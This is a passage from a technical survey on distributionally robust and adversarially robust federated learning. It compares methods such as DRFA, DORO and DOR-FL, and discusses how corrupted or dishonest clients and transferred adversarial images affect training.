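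Mohri and colleagues tested the objective on *domains*, groups of data that could each belong to one client or many. In the first experiment, models predict income from census records, where one domain contains 413 people with doctorates and the other contains 32,148 people without. In the second, models classify pictures of shirts, pullovers and T-shirts, with one domain per garment. In the third, models predict words in documents and film dialogue and are scored by perplexity, where lower is better.

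| Experiment | Training | All data | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, % correct | Ordinary | 82.1 | 69.6 |
| | Worst mixture | 80.1 | 71.5 |
| Clothing, % correct | Ordinary | 81.8 | 71.2 |
| | Worst mixture | 82.3 | 74.5 |
| Text, perplexity | Ordinary | 68.2 | 97.0 |
| | Worst mixture | 80.0 | 86.3 |

The gains on the worst domain are modest. For income, performance on the doctorate group rose by two points, but overall performance fell by two points. On text, perplexity fell by 11% for documents but rose by 26% for dialogue, from 62.5 to 78.5. The clothing result shows no apparent loss elsewhere, but accuracy on shirts varied a great deal over the 50 runs (the paper gives ±7.8 for ordinary training and ±6.0 for the new objective).

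The objective has a statistical problem when there are many clients, because a client with little data can have a high loss by chance. Mohri and colleagues therefore suggest grouping similar clients and add a penalty that keeps the weights near the clients' shares of the data. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) also pools clients, because the theoretical guarantee depends on the smallest dataset and a typical device holds only a few hundred examples.

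### The cost in communication

The original algorithm updates the weights after every training step, so the server has to contact clients each time. Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging*, reduce this with a method called DRFA. One round works as follows:

1. The server draws m clients, with probabilities given by the weights λ. It sends them the model and a random step number between 1 and τ.
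2. Each client trains for τ steps and returns two models, the final one and a snapshot from the chosen step.
3. The server averages the final models to get the new shared model, and averages the snapshots separately.
4. It sends the average snapshot to m clients drawn with equal probability, who report their losses on it.
5. It raises those clients' weights in proportion to the reported losses and projects the weights back.

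A snapshot at a random step represents all τ models along the way, so one update of the client weights approximates τ small updates. Without the equal probabilities in step 4, a client whose weight has reached zero would never report again.

For convex losses and T training steps, the number of rounds grows as T^(3/4) instead of T. Leaving constants aside, 10,000 steps would need 1,000 rounds instead of 10,000, but each round has two exchanges, so the saving is nearer fivefold. But the guaranteed error shrinks more slowly, as 1/T^(3/8) instead of 1/√T. The guarantee for neural networks is very weak because it bounds only how far training is from a stationary point, and halving that bound takes 256 times as many steps.

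In the main experiment, ten clients each held one class of clothing from Fashion-MNIST and trained a linear classifier. DRFA brought the worst client to 50% accuracy in fewer rounds than the original algorithm, while ordinary federated averaging had not done so after 300 rounds. DRFA and ordinary averaging had about the same average accuracy. On lines from Shakespeare's plays, split among 100 clients by character, ordinary averaging did as well as DRFA for the worst client. Deng and colleagues attributed this to the characters' similar language.

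### When the worst client is corrupted

Suppose three clients have losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 3.0, and each starts with a weight of 1/3. With a step size of 0.3 for the weights, the first update changes them to 0.04, 0.07 and 0.88. If the losses stay the same, the second update gives the third client a weight of 1 and the others weights of 0.

That is the right response if the third client is a hospital with unusual patients. But suppose the client has the same kind of images as the others, in five classes, with random labels. No model can achieve an expected loss below ln 5 ≈ 1.61 on random labels, and a model can reach 1.61 only by giving all five classes equal probability. Minimising the worst client's loss therefore produces a model that guesses, which has a loss of 1.61 on the honest clients too.

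Averaging with equal weights works much better here. Two thirds of the labels are right and the rest are random, so the best model gives the correct class a probability of 73% and each of the others 7%. It is less confident than it should be, but it still picks the right class every time.

In DRFA, an attacker can gain influence without bad data, because clients report their own losses and these set the weights that determine who trains in the next round. A client that reports a false loss of 3.0 is soon chosen for nearly every place, whereas the attacker in the backdoor experiment had to scale up an update to gain influence. Deng and colleagues mention that a malicious client might send a very large false value and propose penalising the weights as a remedy, but they report no experiment with such a client.

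The penalty from *Agnostic Federated Learning* subtracts μ times the chi-squared distance between the weights and the data shares. With equal shares and μ = 1, losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 3.0 give weights of 0.17, 0.19 and 0.64. The third client still has almost two thirds of the weight, and if it reports a loss of 30 instead of 3.0, it gets all of it. A penalty like this would also need a cap on the reported losses.

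Pooling clients into groups dilutes a corrupted client's loss more reliably. If the third client, with a loss of 3.0, shares a group with nine clients whose losses are 0.2, the group's average loss is only 0.48. But pooling would equally dilute the loss of an honest client at 3.0, whom the objective was supposed to help.

### Discarding the highest losses

The same conflict arises among the examples in a single dataset. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to predict reoffending from 5,049 criminal records in the COMPAS dataset. DRO objectives that put more weight on examples with high losses did worse than ordinary training, on average and for the demographic group with the lowest accuracy, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training.

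Zhai and colleagues then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining 4,049, DRO became accurate and stable. This is weaker evidence than it seems that outliers caused the problem, because the procedure removes genuine hard cases along with errors. In a second, cleaner test, they flipped 20% of the remaining labels. Ordinary training got only slightly worse, while the DRO methods became unstable again and much less accurate.

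Their remedy, DORO, discards the highest fraction ε of the losses in each batch and applies the DRO objective to the rest. In the ten-task example used for DR-MAML, where a single loss of 2.0 brought the tail risk to 1.25, DORO with ε = 0.1 would drop that loss and leave a tail risk of 0.32. On the original COMPAS data, DORO was more accurate and more stable than plain DRO.

DORO requires the user to choose ε, which should be at least the true share of corrupted examples, but that share is usually unknown. Training is also not guaranteed to converge. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticises DORO for this and notes that DORO's filter can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

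For example, suppose that 60 of 100 numbers are honest and equal 0, and the other 40 are corrupted and equal 10. The estimate starts at 10, the loss is the squared distance, and the filter discards the 40 numbers with the highest losses, all of which are honest zeros. The remaining 20 zeros and 40 tens have a mean of 6.67, which becomes the new estimate. The zeros are still farther from it than the tens, so the filter keeps discarding zeros and the estimate stays at 6.67. If it had started at 0, it would have been exactly right. With only ten corrupted numbers and a filter that discards ten, the estimate recovers from either start.

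Trimming one third of the three clients would discard the one with a loss of 3.0 and train for the one with a loss of 0.3. This protects the model if the discarded client has random labels, but abandons that client if it is the unusual hospital. The loss is high in both cases, so the algorithm needs other information to tell them apart.

### Outlier scores and movable data

*Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) supplies that information through a function h, which gives suspicious examples a high score. For medical data, h might flag physically impossible measurements. The paper's method, DOR-FL, subtracts h from the loss, so the opponent gains little by emphasising a suspicious example.

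DOR-FL also changes the uncertainty set. An ordinary Wasserstein ball handles outliers badly because the penalty for moving them grows with distance. If 5% of the data lie 100 units from where they should be, and the penalty is the squared distance, moving them back adds 0.05 × 100² = 500. A ball large enough to include the clean distribution would then include many absurd ones too. DOR-FL also allows an example's probability to be reduced, with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Dropping the same 5% adds −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05, times a constant β, however far away they are.

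After the researchers replace the radius with a penalty ρ, the objective becomes

min over θ of max over λ of Σᵢ λᵢ E[exp(s/(ρβ))],

where s is the highest value of the loss minus h, minus ρ times the cost of moving the example. The expectation runs over client i's examples, and the server raises λᵢ in proportion to the exponential.

The exponential makes the outlier score h very important. With ρβ = 1, no movement and no outlier score, examples with losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 3.0 contribute 1.2, 1.3 and 20.1, so the corrupted client gains weight even faster than before. A score of 2.8 on its examples would bring 20.1 down to 1.2. But the clients compute these values themselves, and a dishonest one could leave h out. Wang and colleagues report substantial improvements over earlier methods on synthetic and real data, but they say that they address bad examples within a client's dataset, which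 they distinguish from clients that are malicious as a whole.

*Learning while Respecting Privacy and Robustness to Distributional Uncertainties and Adversarial Data* describes an earlier method that uses an ordinary Wasserstein ball and has no outlier score. Apart from having no adaptation step, it differs from Robust FedML mainly in that it learns both the model and the penalty for moving an example. Learning the penalty makes the adversarial perturbations shrink less as the model becomes less sensitive, but they can still shrink because the theory requires the penalty to stay above a lower bound.

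### Adversarial training when clients' data differ

Clients can also defend against perturbed inputs by running PGD training locally. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* that this can greatly reduce accuracy when clients hold different mixtures of classes. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, ten of whom trained in each round, and limited perturbations to about 8/255. The table gives percentage accuracy.

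| Training | Similar clients: clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Differing clients: clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 61.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| PGD training | 58.8 | 26.1 | 22.1 | 15.3 | 13.0 | 8.6 |
| TRADES | 68.6 | 25.5 | 20.9 | 46.3 | 22.1 | 17.9 |
| DBFAT | 72.2 | 29.0 | 24.3 | 52.2 | 27.0 | 21.2 |

When clients' data differ, PGD training leaves a ten-class model with 15.3% clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a client with few examples of some classes produces equally unbalanced adversarial examples. These are harder to fit than clean examples, so the local models drift further apart and the averaged model performs worse.

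The size of the collapse is uncertain. In a comparison of training methods elsewhere in the same paper, PGD training reaches 46.8% clean accuracy when clients differ and 58.0% when they are similar, a smaller drop than ordinary training shows in the table above. The way the data were split may explain the discrepancy. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD training lost only three points of clean accuracy when the clients differed. It is more certain that TRADES, which keeps a loss on clean images, has much better clean accuracy than plain PGD training in both settings, as the centralised meta-learning experiments suggest it would.

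DBFAT, the paper's own method, pulls each client's predictions on perturbed images towards the shared model's predictions on clean ones. It also gives more weight to images on which PGD can fool the model in few steps. If PGD needs dᵢ steps for image i, the weight is 1 − dᵢ/Σd. In a batch of 50 images that need five steps on average, an image that needs one step gets a weight of 0.996 and one that needs ten gets 0.96. Removing the weights lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.2% to 48.4%, though it is hard to see how such similar weights could matter that much.

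All these clients share one classifier. In federated meta-learning, each client adapts the model to its own classes, which might reduce the problem, but the experiments don't test this.

### Attacks that pass from one client to another

A client receives the shared model in every round, so it knows a good deal about the other clients' models. Xiong and colleagues studied an attacker that follows the training protocol, computes adversarial images on its own local model and sends them to other clients. A single participant can carry out this query attack.

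The clients use FedProx, a form of federated averaging that penalises local models for moving far from the shared one. The researchers measure transfer by the gap between the attacker's loss and the victim's loss on the same adversarial image, where a small gap means the attack transfers. Their theorem bounds this gap by a constant times the distance between the two models' parameters. Both models start the round from the same point, so this distance can grow only through differences in their local gradients, which the researchers trace to differences in the clients' class proportions.

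The bound as printed takes the absolute value of the summed differences between class proportions, which is always zero because both sets of proportions sum to 1. The argument works with the sum of absolute differences, which the experiments also measure. It also assumes that images of one class produce the same average gradient at every client. Because the bound is only an upper bound, it shows that similar clients are exposed to each other's attacks but not that different clients are safe.

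On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the gap did tend to grow with the difference in class proportions. The rank correlations were a little over 0.4 and 0.5, so this difference leaves most of the variation in the gap unexplained.

The next table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 from a multi-step variant of FGSM. The last row for each network gives results with an added filter that splits the image into components and scales each one by a learned weight.

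| Network | Training | Similar clients: clean | Attacked | Differing clients: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | Ordinary | 94.5 | below 1 | 87.0 | below 1 |
| | Adversarial | 93.5 | 81.6 | 86.1 | 47.5 |
| | Adversarial with filter | 92.6 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 52.6 |
| WideResNet | Ordinary | 88.7 | below 1 | 75.6 | below 1 |
| | Adversarial | 86.0 | 80.6 | 74.5 | 47.5 |
| | Adversarial with filter | 86.4 | 83.9 | 77.5 | 56.7 |

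Undefended models have less than 1% accuracy under attack in both settings, so differences between clients give them no useful protection. With adversarial training, accuracy under attack is 33 to 34 points lower when the clients differ (right-hand columns), so the differences weaken the defence far more than they reduce the attack's transfer. Part of that drop may come from the training schedule, because clients with differing data trained for three local epochs per round and the others for one.

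The filter adds one to four points when clients are similar and five to nine when they differ. These figures are not comparable with the 20% to 30% that Zhang and colleagues measured, because their attacker used the gradients of the model under test. An attacker who knew about the filter might do more damage.

Support attacks transfer poorly to unknown models, but this limits them less in federated meta-learning. Every client receives the same initialisation and moves only a few steps away from it during adaptation, so a dishonest client has the parameters that an attack like MetaAttacker needs. It would still need the victim's support images, or a substitute for them, and a way to alter the images the victim uses.
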